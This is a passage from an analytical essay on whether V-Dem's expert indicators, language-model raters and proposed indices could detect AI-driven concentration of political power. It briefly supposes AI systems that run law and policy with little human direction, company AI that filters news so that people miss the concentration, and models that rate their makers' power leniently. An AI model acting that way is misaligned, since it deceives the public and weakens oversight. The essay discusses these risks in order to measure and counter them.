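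These arguments are about what could happen and don't provide estimates of how much power has already shifted. Some forces could also spread power more widely. Hadshar notes that competition between developers could give many people access to equally capable AI. In *AI and Democracy*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, George and Klaus (2026) describe a Californian programme in which officials use AI to analyse what residents want from policy.

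### Five kinds of controller

Suppose a country currently deserves answer 3 on both questions, meaning that rich people have more power than others, but people of average income have almost as much, and every social group has some power. The table shows what should happen if experts follow V-Dem's wording.

| Who gains power | Wealth answer | Social group answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rich owners of AI companies | Falls to 2 or lower | Stays at 3 unless the owners' social group gains a monopoly |
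| Officials who control AI but are not rich | Stays at 3, or rises to 4 if wealth stops bringing influence | Stays at 3 unless the officials' social group gains a monopoly |
| Controllers in another country | Stays at 3 unless rich residents gain too | Stays at 3 |
| AI systems with little human direction | Stays at 3 if all people lose influence in proportion | Stays at 3 |
| Anyone who holds power but has not used it | Probably stays at 3 | Probably stays at 3 |

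The wealth question best fits the case where the controllers of AI are its rich owners. If they could block any tax or labour law they disliked, while people of average income still influenced matters the owners cared less about, such as school timetables, the answer should fall to 2. If people of average income had little say even on those matters, it should fall to 1. But in a country that already deserves a 1, AI billionaires could take power from the old landowners and bankers without changing the answer.

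V-Dem tells its experts to disregard the ordinary difference in power between officeholders and other citizens. So if a president and a few salaried officials used AI to watch opponents and replace disobedient civil servants, neither the wealth score nor the social group score should fall, though V-Dem's indicators of civil liberties and checks on the executive should. In practice, the social group score might also fall, because experts seem to lower it when a government excludes nearly everybody.

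The scores cannot easily capture the power of foreign controllers, because experts rate one country at a time and V-Dem does not try to measure democracy at the global level. Suppose that a small country's hospitals, banks and tax office all use AI from one American company, and the company gets a privacy law withdrawn by threatening to end the service. Residents have lost some control over their laws, but rich and poor have lost it equally, so the wealth answer stays at 3. Hadshar considers a future in which one country or company becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. Even then, every other country could receive a perfect score for equality among its own people.

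The wealth score could still fall in countries that have no AI companies. If local factory owners use foreign AI to replace their workers, the owners gain bargaining power at home. The score would then reflect a political effect of AI, but not the power of the people who control AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry about AI systems that no person really directs. In such a future, elections continue, but ministers rely on advice they can't check, and AI systems draft and apply much of the law. AI systems are neither wealthy people nor a social group in V-Dem's sense. An expert could choose answer 0 because of the phrase "almost no influence", but the rest of that answer, that wealthy people have a near-monopoly on power, would be false.

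Unused power is also hard to rate because V-Dem's six signs of power are mostly things that people do or obtain, such as voting, winning representation and influencing decisions. Only one, setting the political agenda, is an ability. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure outcomes one favours, even if others resist, and they treat acquiring it and using it as separate steps. A company that could switch off a country's payment system, but had never threatened to, would show few of V-Dem's signs. If ministers dropped a bill because they feared a shutdown, however, the company would have influenced a decision, and an expert who learned why they dropped it should lower the rating.

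This is probably the most serious gap in an early warning, because a country can limit someone's power most easily before they start to use it.

Because of these differences, similar shifts of power could affect scores in some countries but not in others. George and Klaus contrast the United States, where a few private companies lead in AI, with China's state-led model. The most likely controllers of AI are therefore rich owners in the United States and officials in China, although Chinese AI companies have rich owners too. In most other countries, the main controllers live abroad. The wealth indicator is therefore better suited to the United States than to almost any other country.

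### A small fall rated by five experts

Even if rich owners gain power, the score falls only if experts change their ratings. An idealised example gives a sense of how likely they are to do so.

Suppose a country's latent value on the wealth indicator falls by 0.3, from 1.0 to 0.7, which is about the fall per decade that the largest of Cole's estimates implied for the United States. Five experts all switch between answers at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Each perceives the country with an error that stays the same from year to year. The errors are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which is realistic because Marquardt's estimate of average reliability on the social group question implies errors of about 0.87.

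Because the errors don't change, each expert's perception falls by 0.3. The perception of an expert with no error falls from 1.0 to 0.7, and the expert gives answer 3 both times. The perception of an expert with an error of −0.4 falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which crosses the threshold at 0.5, so the expert moves from answer 3 to answer 2.

| Threshold | Errors for which the expert crosses it | Probability |
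|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to −0.2 | 11.2% |
| −0.5 | −1.5 to −1.2 | 4.8% |
| −1.5 | −2.5 to −2.2 | 0.8% |

These add up to a probability of about 0.26 that each expert lowers the rating. The probability that none of the five does so is (1 − 0.265)^5, or 21%. In that case the score stays the same, because V-Dem merges years in which no expert changes a rating. There is a 67% chance that one or two experts lower their ratings and a 12% chance that at least three do. The 12% figure matters because, according to V-Dem, a considerable decline in an indicator typically means that several experts independently agree that things have become worse.

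The chances improve quickly if power continues to shift. The next table assumes that the latent value is 1.0 in 2026 and falls by 0.3 each year.

| Year rated | Latent value | No expert has lowered the rating | At least three have | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.7 | 21% | 12% | March 2028 |
| 2028 | 0.4 | 2% | 58% | March 2029 |
| 2029 | 0.1 | Under 0.1% | 96% | March 2030 |

The drop in the score would probably also not pass V-Dem's usual test of significance until the third year. Even if the model estimated the five experts' perceptions exactly, the experts' errors would leave the score with a standard deviation of about 0.41. The 68% intervals of two such scores overlap until the scores differ by 0.82, and the latent value doesn't fall that far until 2029.

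### Assumptions that help or hurt the indicator

The most favourable assumption is that experts perceive the whole fall. If they perceived only half of it in the first year, the chance that none of them lowered the rating would rise from 21% to 50%, and the chance that at least three did would drop from 12% to 2%. They could easily miss half if companies influenced ministers in private. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, the companies' AI systems also filter the news and advise the public, so most people see little sign that power is becoming concentrated, and V-Dem's experts would be reading the same news.

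The example also assumes that experts reconsider their answer every year. Many probably repeat last year's answer unless something prompts them to think again, which would further delay the fall in the score.

The indicator works better if each expert's error stays the same from year to year, because experts then lower a rating only when power has really shifted. If the error were drawn anew every year, an expert would have a 35% chance of giving a lower rating than the year before even if nothing had changed, and one or two lower ratings would mean very little. Real experts' errors are much closer to constant, since experts can see their earlier ratings and rarely change them without a reason, though they sometimes do so by mistake.

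Independent errors make it more likely that at least one of the five experts lowers the rating, but less likely that at least three do. If all five shared exactly the same error, they would all cross a threshold together or not at all. The chance that nobody lowered the rating would rise from 21% to 74%, and the chance that at least three did would rise from 12% to 26%.

Other assumptions make the indicator look worse than it may be. The country starts exactly midway between two thresholds, so five perfectly accurate experts would all answer 3 in both years. If it had started at 0.6, all five would have switched to answer 2 in the first year. With errors as large as 1, the starting point matters much less, and identical thresholds also make little difference.

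The size of the shift matters most. If AI caused a fall of 1.0 in a single year, each expert would have a 93% chance of lowering the rating, and at least three would almost certainly do so. The indicator is therefore much better at detecting a rapid, visible seizure of power by the rich than a slow one, although people least need an indicator to notice the rapid, visible kind.

### Yearly releases and the pace of AI

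Our World in Data's *Equal access to power index* (2026), which republishes V-Dem's index of access to power, lists March 2027 as the expected date of its next update. A shift that begins in January 2027 can first affect the scores released in March 2028, 14 months later. In the example, the probability that at least three experts have lowered their ratings does not pass 50% until March 2029, 26 months after the shift begins.

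*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the normal pace, 14 months would bring as much progress as 12 ordinary years, and 26 months as much as 22. In the paper's example of a twentieth century at this speed, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, so both could happen between two V-Dem releases.

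*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that in February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system around the middle of 2030. That date would also leave only four V-Dem releases before such AI arrives, from March 2027 to March 2030.

Political power can shift more slowly than technology advances. A company that needs a new law to gain power has to wait for parliaments and courts, which have fixed schedules, and this gives experts more time to notice the shift. But a company can make ministries dependent on its services, or replace its workers, without waiting for a vote.

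V-Dem's method of identifying declining democracies shows how caution can add to the delay. Its yearly report sets a high threshold for counting a country as moving toward autocracy, because small drops may be measurement error. Once a country passes the threshold, V-Dem dates the decline back to the year it began. Ten of the 44 countries on the list for 2025 were new that year, and V-Dem has raised its count for 2021 since first publishing it. This is a sensible way to write history, but someone who needs a warning has to wait for the corrected count. The method uses the electoral index, and applying similar rules to the wealth indicator would involve the same choice between false alarms and late warnings.

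V-Dem could shorten part of the delay by surveying experts on the United States, China and a few other countries every three months. This would cost much less than rating the whole world, but it wouldn't help experts notice private influence any sooner.

### Advantages of asking experts

The main argument for the indicators is that experts can learn about influence that statistics don't capture. Suppose the US Treasury began showing its draft tax rules to an AI company before anyone else and removing whatever the company disliked. Published figures on lobbying and campaign donations might not change. But a scholar of tax policy could hear about the arrangement from former officials, or notice that the rules had started to favour the company, and lower the rating.

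V-Dem's wording also doesn't specify how the rich gain power, so experts can consider donations, the influence companies have when the government depends on them, and any new methods that emerge. An indicator based only on donations or only on government contracts would miss some of these.

Experts can respond quickly when a change is visible. The United States' score on the liberal democracy index fell by 0.18 in 2025, and V-Dem writes that only six countries have had larger one-year drops since 2000. Five of those drops followed military coups, and the sixth followed the Tunisian president's seizure of extra powers. Experts recorded the American drop without a coup, although dismissals and executive orders gave them plenty of public evidence.

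Another advantage is that the series reaches back to 1789 for some countries, while an index created especially for AI would have no such history. V-Dem used its past scores to show how unusual the American drop was. Of 25,464 yearly country scores on the liberal democracy index, only 36 followed a larger one-year fall. A researcher could make the same comparison for the wealth indicator, though it would be imperfect because experts rated most of the past with hindsight. If one country in ten had lost 0.3 points in a typical year before modern AI, another such loss would not suggest that anything new was happening.

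Anyone looking for early signs can check V-Dem's file of individual ratings as well as the combined score. The file would show if even one expert had lowered a rating. In the example, there is a 79% chance that at least one expert does so in the first year.

A lower rating from a single expert could be a reason to look more closely at a country, but it would be weak evidence on its own because false alarms could be common. If each expert had a 2% chance per year of lowering a rating for no good reason, at least one of five experts would do so in about 10% of countries each year, or roughly 17 of the 179 that V-Dem rates.

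### Whether AI caused a fall

A lower wealth score would show that experts think the rich have gained power over others, but not how they gained it. The decline of trade unions, a court ruling on campaign finance or the sale of a television network could each lower the score. George and Klaus note a similar problem in research on elections, where some scholars argue that technology does damage by interacting with wider political and social conditions, not on its own.

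Elon Musk's role in American politics shows how hard it would be to separate these causes. Musk made most of his fortune from cars and rockets, spent heavily on the 2024 election, and also founded an AI company. If the American wealth score fell for 2025, his influence might be one reason. But no one could tell from the experts' ratings alone how much AI added to that influence.

Other indicators can help narrow down who gained power. In the United States, checks on the executive and freedom of expression fell steeply in 2025, which suggests that the government gained power. If the wealth score fell while these measures stayed the same, it would be more likely that private owners had gained power. The indicators would still not distinguish the owners of AI companies from the owners of banks or oil fields.

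Comparing countries could help isolate AI's effect. Suppose the wealth score fell by an average of 0.4 points in countries where companies had replaced many workers with AI, and by 0.1 in similar countries where they had not. The 0.3-point difference would estimate AI's effect if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This is a strong assumption, since countries that adopt AI early tend to be richer and have larger technology companies. The method also wouldn't work well for the controllers of the most advanced systems, because they are based in so few countries.

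A simpler approach would be to ask the experts who lower the wealth rating which groups gained influence and what events showed it. V-Dem already has comment fields and could add this as a short question. Other researchers could check an answer such as "AI companies now write the rules on data centres". Experts who had read a lot about AI might name it too readily, so V-Dem should ask for events as well as causes.

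Even with good data, it may not be possible to separate the effects of AI cleanly from those of other causes. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic, political and cultural changes to reinforce one another. For example, a company might use profits from AI to lobby for weaker labour laws, which then allow it to replace more workers and earn more. Both AI and lobbying would contribute to the workers' loss of power, and each would have had a smaller effect without the other.

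A steady score would be equally hard to interpret. If AI lowered the wealth indicator by 0.3 points while a new limit on political donations raised it by 0.3, the score would not change. The public might conclude that AI had made no difference, even though it had offset the gain in equality from the donation limit.

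## Language models as raters and indices made for AI

Asking experts once a year is slow, and V-Dem's questions about who holds power don't mention AI. Some researchers have put V-Dem's questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the models can answer at any time and at almost no cost. Others have designed indices about AI and power.

### Language models in the experts' place

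In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B to rate 171 countries for 2023 on 53 V-Dem indicators. The preprint's list of indicators includes both the wealth and the social group indicator. Each request contained V-Dem's question, its answer categories, a country's name and an instruction to reply only with a number. The models received no documents or sample ratings, so their ratings had to come from what they had learned in training. The exercise cost less than €150, while paying people to do the same work would probably cost tens of thousands of euros.

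Weidmann and colleagues measured how closely language models' ratings matched V-Dem's across the indicators for each country. If V-Dem rates a country high on religious freedom and low on judicial independence, a good model should do the same. The average correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. These figures don't show whether a model can rank countries by how evenly rich and poor people share power, which is what a user of the wealth indicator would most want to know.

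A model's ratings can also correlate highly with V-Dem's and still be too low or too high overall. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.28 points lower than V-Dem's on average and too low in about 80% of countries. Llama's were 0.5 points higher on average and too high in 97% of countries. Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the difference to about 0.1.

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the test with three newer models. One of them, JEV, is a commercial model that gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text.

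| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem | Average difference from V-Dem | Same rating as V-Dem | Same rating where V-Dem's changed from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

All three newer models rated slightly too harshly. Combining them would still leave an average difference of −0.14, because none was too lenient to offset the others. GPT-6 Luna is one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and Denney and DiGiuseppe ran it without reasoning, so stronger models may do better.

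The differences between models would make it harder to track change over time. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna would raise the average rating by 0.19 points even if no country had changed. To avoid false trends, researchers would have to rate every past year again with each new model.

This would at least be cheap. At the lowest price that Denney and DiGiuseppe report for GPT-6 Luna, rating all 53 indicators for 171 countries costs about 11 cents, so weekly ratings would cost about $6 a year. But a model's training doesn't cover later events, so weekly ratings would be useful only if the model also received new documents.

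The last column of the table matters most for early warning. V-Dem's rating changed between 2022 and 2023 in 877 of 9,041 cases, or about 10%, and the models did much worse on these than on the rest. Copying the 2022 ratings would have matched 90% of the 2023 ratings, far more than any model did, but would have missed every change. High overall agreement is therefore a poor sign that a rater notices change. A better test would ask a model to rate both years and compare the change in its ratings with the change in V-Dem's.

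GPT-6 Luna was also far too confident. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 91%, but only 52% of them matched V-Dem's. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its rate of agreement with V-Dem.

Models' ratings differ most from V-Dem's for the countries on which V-Dem's experts disagree most, which are mainly poorer and less democratic. The experts' ratings had an average standard deviation of about 0.25 for Denmark and Switzerland but about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Models therefore can't be relied on to resolve these disagreements, where help would be most useful, though they aren't necessarily wrong, since V-Dem's own scores are also less certain for these countries.

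The wealth question may be especially hard for a language model. Weidmann and colleagues think the texts models learn from seldom discuss explicitly whether political power depends on socioeconomic position. They looked more closely at El Salvador and Niger, where the models did badly, and found that errors on such questions were no larger than errors on easily observed matters such as party bans. Two countries are too few to rule out that the wealth question is harder in general.

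Language models rate better when they are given a text to rate. In *Populism Meets AI* (2025), the best models came close to human graders in rating how populist twelve political speeches were. But a speech contains everything a grader needs to rate it, while no single document shows how much influence rich people have over a government.

### Whether models provide independent evidence

A model's agreement with V-Dem would be impressive if the model had not drawn on V-Dem's ratings. Weidmann and colleagues used the release that covers 2023 because V-Dem published it after both models' training data ended. Neither model could have memorised the 2023 ratings. However, the 2022 ratings were already public, and 90% of them were the same as those for 2023.

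The models probably hadn't memorised V-Dem's tables accurately, since they matched only about half of the ratings. They could still have learned a country's general reputation from the many articles that cite V-Dem. Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that this is a greater concern for the three newer models, which learned from texts written after the 2023 ratings came out.

Songhori (2026) faces the same problem in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*. Four models scored the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries, mostly decade by decade, on a scale from 0 to 10. Songhori compared one model's civil society scores with a V-Dem index, and calls this comparison a check of consistency, not accuracy, because V-Dem is almost certainly in the training data. The median correlation across the twelve countries was 0.51 for the scores and 0.33 for changes from one period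 to the next.

The four models also agreed with one another more about some countries than others. Their agreement on changes in civil society's power (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.83 for Chile, where a coup in 1973 and a return to democracy in 1990 mark clear breaks, but 0.47 for the United States. If models, like experts, are better at detecting change when a dramatic event marks it, they won't help much in detecting a gradual gain in power by American AI companies.

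Even a model that had never seen V-Dem's data would have been trained on many of the same newspapers and scholarly articles that V-Dem's experts read. If those sources overlooked a company's influence, the model's ratings and the experts' ratings could both leave it out. Agreement between experts and models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Disagreement may be more useful because it gives someone a reason to look at a country again.

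The author suggests a cleaner test, which would use a question that V-Dem has never asked. Researchers could record the models' answers before V-Dem publishes the experts' ratings, so that no model could have learned them. The test would still not remove errors that come from shared sources.

### AI companies' models as judges of AI companies

The companies that might gain power from AI also make most of the models that could rate that power. If lawmakers used GPT-6 to judge whether technology companies had too much influence, OpenAI would have an interest in the answer. The ratings could be biased even if OpenAI falsified nothing, because training a model to avoid unsupported accusations against companies could also make it less likely to rate one of them as dominating a government.

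No published study seems to have tested whether models underrate their makers' power. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which examines whether models treat political topics even-handedly in different languages, provides some indirect evidence. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded texts by several models, including its own, and rated its own 0.45 percentage points less favourably. This is mildly reassuring, but judging whether a text is balanced is very different from judging whether Google has too much influence over a government.

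The author suggests testing this directly with descriptions of an invented country in which one company regularly gets laws changed. The company would be OpenAI in one version, Google in another, and an invented company in a third. If OpenAI's model rated power as 0.3 points more equal when the company was OpenAI than when it was Google, and Google's model did the reverse, that would be strong evidence of favouritism. If both models gave the same ratings in every version, the company's name would seem not to matter, though the models might still be too lenient toward AI companies in general.

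Using models from several developers would make it harder for one company to influence the result. Including models with open weights, such as Qwen, would also help, because anyone can keep a copy and check that it gives the same ratings later. If a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can change it without telling users.

Outsiders could try to influence the ratings too. If a model searches the web before it answers, a government or company could publish hundreds of articles describing its critics as powerful and itself as weak. V-Dem's anonymous experts would be harder to reach, though they also read the news.

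*Clash of Languages* finds that models' political stance also shifts with the language of the request. But when Songhori translated the requests for five countries into a local language, the scores moved by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on the ten-point scale. The models often still reasoned in English, though, so the translation may not have made them draw on different sources.

### Models as research assistants

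A model could also collect evidence and leave the rating to people. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann plan a pilot in which an OpenAI model searches the web and writes background information with references for each country, year and indicator. Experts would check and rank this information. The pilot uses version 16 of V-Dem's data to prepare for an experiment during data collection for version 17.

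This would let outsiders see what led an expert to change a rating, and it could help experts notice changes sooner. But the pilot covers indicators that depend mainly on events, and the wealth indicator usually doesn't.

Giving experts the same background summary could also make their errors more alike. If it raised the correlation between any two experts' errors from 0.5 to 0.8, five experts would provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones, instead of 1.7. For questions about technology companies, an AI company's model would also determine which evidence the experts saw first. Giving the summaries to a random half of the experts would show how much they changed the ratings.

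*From Text to Events* (2026) describes another way to make evidence easier to check. It uses a model to extract nearly 200,000 political events in 228 countries from Freedom House's yearly country reports from 1990 to 2024, and links each event to the passage that mentions it. This method would miss influence that leaves no public trace, and because the reports are yearly, it would be no faster than V-Dem.

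### The AI Power Disparity Index

Researchers proposed the AI Power Disparity Index in 2025 to measure how much power four groups have over one another: technology companies, governments, academics and civil society, which includes the general public. For each pair of groups, it would describe several aspects of power. A technology company's power over a government, for example, would include:

- its resources, such as money, data, computing power and expertise;
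- the means by which it uses them, such as lobbying;
- the government decisions it can affect;
- how much it changes the probability of each decision;
- what it costs the company to exert influence and the government to comply.

Suppose a bill to limit data centres would have a 60% chance of passing if a company did nothing, and a 20% chance if the company lobbied against it. The company's influence would be 40 percentage points. This definition is much more precise than a "dominant hold" on power, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the lobbying. Someone would have to estimate the 60%, relying on the same kind of judgment that V-Dem's experts make.

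The index doesn't exist yet. Its designers follow a ten-step handbook for building indices and have worked mainly on the first step, the theoretical framework. They propose to choose the groups, indicators and data sources through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews, in which experts see a summary of everyone's answers and can revise their own.

Collecting the data would be a large task. Four groups have 12 relationships, since each can have power over the other three. With six aspects of power for each relationship, the index would need 72 entries. If it treated ten technology companies separately, it would have 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries.

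The index would cover the power of particular companies over governments, which the wealth indicator leaves out. It would be worse at showing which citizens had lost power, because civil society includes both rich and poor people. Its designers also restrict it to power that somebody exercises, so although it would record a company's growing resources, it would otherwise have the same difficulty as V-Dem with power that a company holds but hasn't used.

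### Measures of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how far AI replaces people in the economy, culture and politics.

| Area | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income; share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; how much money AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI creates; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are |
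| Politics | Complexity of legislation; AI's role in making policy, applying law and producing propaganda; how well elections and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

Some of these would be easy to update. Many governments, for example, already publish labour's share of national income, often every quarter. This share could fall before people lost political influence, so it might be an early sign. But it also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions or higher rents.

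Other measures are harder to interpret. Laws were becoming longer and more complicated long before ministers could ask AI to draft them. The share of company decisions made by AI depends on what counts as a decision and who is counted as making it. If a manager approves a thousand AI recommendations a day without reading them, the company could report a thousand human decisions.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the more basic objection that measures of AI use don't distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. A programmer who has AI write all the code, for example, may be able to do much more than before. The post suggests adding evidence such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. Interviews would make the measures more informative, but also slower and more expensive.

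These measures also concern how power is divided between people and AI systems, while the wealth indicator concerns how it is divided among people. If one person owned the AI systems that made most company decisions, and those systems did exactly what that person wanted, Kulveit and colleagues' economic measures could show a large loss of human control even though the owner had gained an enormous amount of it.

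A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects measures of this kind for economic, cultural and social systems and shows them beside recent news. A dashboard can respond to events within days, unlike a yearly index. But the news items need to be chosen carefully, because a rise in reports about AI may show only that journalists have become more interested in it.

### An index of exposure to AI-amplified backsliding

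In *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, Snell, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) try to measure the risk to democracy before damage occurs. They argue that existing indices capture only threats that have already materialised, and that a loss of democracy caused by AI may be harder to reverse than earlier losses. Their pilot scores 27 countries on five conditions that AI could make worse: economic inequality, a degraded information environment, conflict within the elite, weak state capacity and political polarisation.

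The criticism of existing indices applies to the wealth and social group indicators, which barely register power that nobody has used yet. A measure of exposure could give more warning, but it would need a correct theory of what makes a country vulnerable, and there are few cases of AI damaging a democracy to test such a theory against.

The pilot uses 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the general health of democracy. Denmark has the best score, 86.2, and China the worst, 28.6. The ten best countries are all liberal democracies. This result is partly by design, because Snell and colleagues included the 88 general indicators so that authoritarian countries would score worse at the same level of AI capability.

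They found that the ranking was usually stable when they changed how they filled gaps, rescaled the data or weighted the indicators, but less stable when they combined the five conditions differently. The pilot uses the ordinary average. With a geometric average, which a single low score pulls down more, New Zealand falls from 10th to 19th place. For example, a country with four scores of 90 and one of 40 has an ordinary average of 80 and a geometric average of about 76.5. A country that scores 78 on all five conditions averages 78 either way, so it ranks below the first country by the ordinary average and above it by the geometric average.

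The pilot also leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch, which Snell and colleagues plan to consider. This is a serious omission because such use is one of the main ways AI could concentrate power.

The author suggests a partial test of the method: calculate the 88 general indicators as they stood in 2010, then check whether countries with low scores lost more democracy by 2025 than others that had been equally democratic in 2010. If they didn't, there would be little reason to expect the indicators to predict damage from AI. A positive result would support only the general part of the index.

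### How the alternatives compare with V-Dem

The last column of this table is the author's assessment, because none of these projects has published a test of how easily someone could manipulate its results.

| Source | What it measures | Frequency | Coverage | Validation | Likely route for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's two indicators | Equality of power between rich and poor, and between social groups | Yearly | About 180 countries | Partial, and weaker for wealth | Misleading the public sources experts read |
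| Language models answering V-Dem's questions | The same, in principle | Any time, given new documents | Any country, but less reliable where experts disagree | Agreement with V-Dem, mostly for one year | Changing a model or flooding the web with text |
| AI Power Disparity Index | Power of AI companies, governments and others over one another | Not yet running | Groups of actors, not countries | None yet | Companies' representatives influencing the choice of indicators |
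| Kulveit and colleagues' measures | How far AI replaces human work and decisions | Varies; some data are quarterly | Best in countries with good statistics | None as a set | Companies relabelling AI decisions as human ones |
| Snell and colleagues' index | Exposure to democratic decline that AI could worsen | One pilot so far | 27 countries | Sensitivity tests only | Adopting laws or policies that exist mainly on paper |

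None of the alternatives could replace the wealth indicator. Only language models address the same question, and researchers have mostly checked their ratings against V-Dem itself. The other alternatives would be more useful alongside the indicator. If labour's share of income fell quickly and AI companies won several disputes with governments, but the wealth score stayed the same, V-Dem's experts would have good reason to reconsider their ratings.

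### Questions V-Dem could add

V-Dem has added questions about technology before, in the Digital Society Survey, which its partner, the Digital Society Project, designed. The survey first appeared in 2019 and covers the years since 2000. Experts rate things such as online censorship, internet shutdowns, false information from governments and parties, and polarisation on social media. The survey shows that V-Dem can work with an outside team, find experts on a new subject and have them rate nearly two decades of past events. Its questions are much more about what governments and parties do online than about technology companies' influence over governments.

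The proposals in the rest of this section are the author's own. The most useful addition would be a question such as "How much influence do companies that develop or operate advanced AI have over national policy?" The question should cover foreign companies, since most countries depend on them, and count cases where officials drop a proposal because they expect a company to object. The answers could run from most to least influence, so that higher scores again mean more equal power.

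| Answer | Influence of AI companies |
|---|---|
| 0 | They can block or dictate almost any national policy they care about |
| 1 | They usually get their way on technology policy, and often on other matters such as tax and labour law |
| 2 | They usually get their way on technology policy, but not on other matters |
| 3 | They sometimes get their way against opposition, about as often as other large industries |
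| 4 | They get their way no more often than unions, consumer groups and other organisations |

A second question could be how many people or institutions would have to agree before someone could use the government's most important AI systems for a new purpose. The answers might range from one person to several independent institutions, such as a ministry, a court and a parliamentary committee. This question would cover officials who aren't rich. It would also measure what people are able to do, so the score could fall before anybody abused that ability. Experts could partly answer it from laws and contracts, though secret military systems would remain hard to rate.

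Both questions would have drawbacks. They would have few past scores for comparison, and experts would rate earlier years with hindsight. Many experts on political equality know little about AI companies, while experts on technology may know little about tax or labour policy. V-Dem could give the questions to both groups in the first year and compare their answers before deciding whom to ask in later years.

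### New vignettes and a mid-year round

New questions need new anchoring vignettes. V-Dem could also use vignettes to find out whether experts react too strongly to the mention of AI. The following example would fit the existing wealth question:

> In Country B, the finance ministry withdraws a tax bill after the owners of the largest AI company object. The same owners have stopped two other bills in the past three years. Most voters supported all three bills. Teachers and shopkeepers still influence decisions about schools and local roads.

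Half of the experts would see the AI version, and the other half would read about the owners of the largest bank. Rich owners have the same influence in both versions, so the average ratings should be equal. If the AI version received lower ratings, part of any future fall in the wealth score might come from experts' alarm about AI.

About 900 V-Dem experts rate political equality, which is enough for such a test. If 700 of them took part and their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 points.

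V-Dem could also hold a short mid-year round for about ten countries, including the United States and China. Experts would answer the wealth question, the social group question and the two new questions in July, and V-Dem could publish provisional results in September. A shift of power in January 2027 could then appear in the published data after eight months instead of fourteen.

More frequent ratings would produce more false alarms. If each expert had a 2% chance of lowering a rating without good reason, at least one expert would do so in about one of the ten countries each round. V-Dem should therefore ask anyone who changed a rating in July to name the events behind the change, and have the other experts on that country consider those events before the next yearly release. Those other experts should give their own ratings first, so that V-Dem can see how many noticed the change independently.
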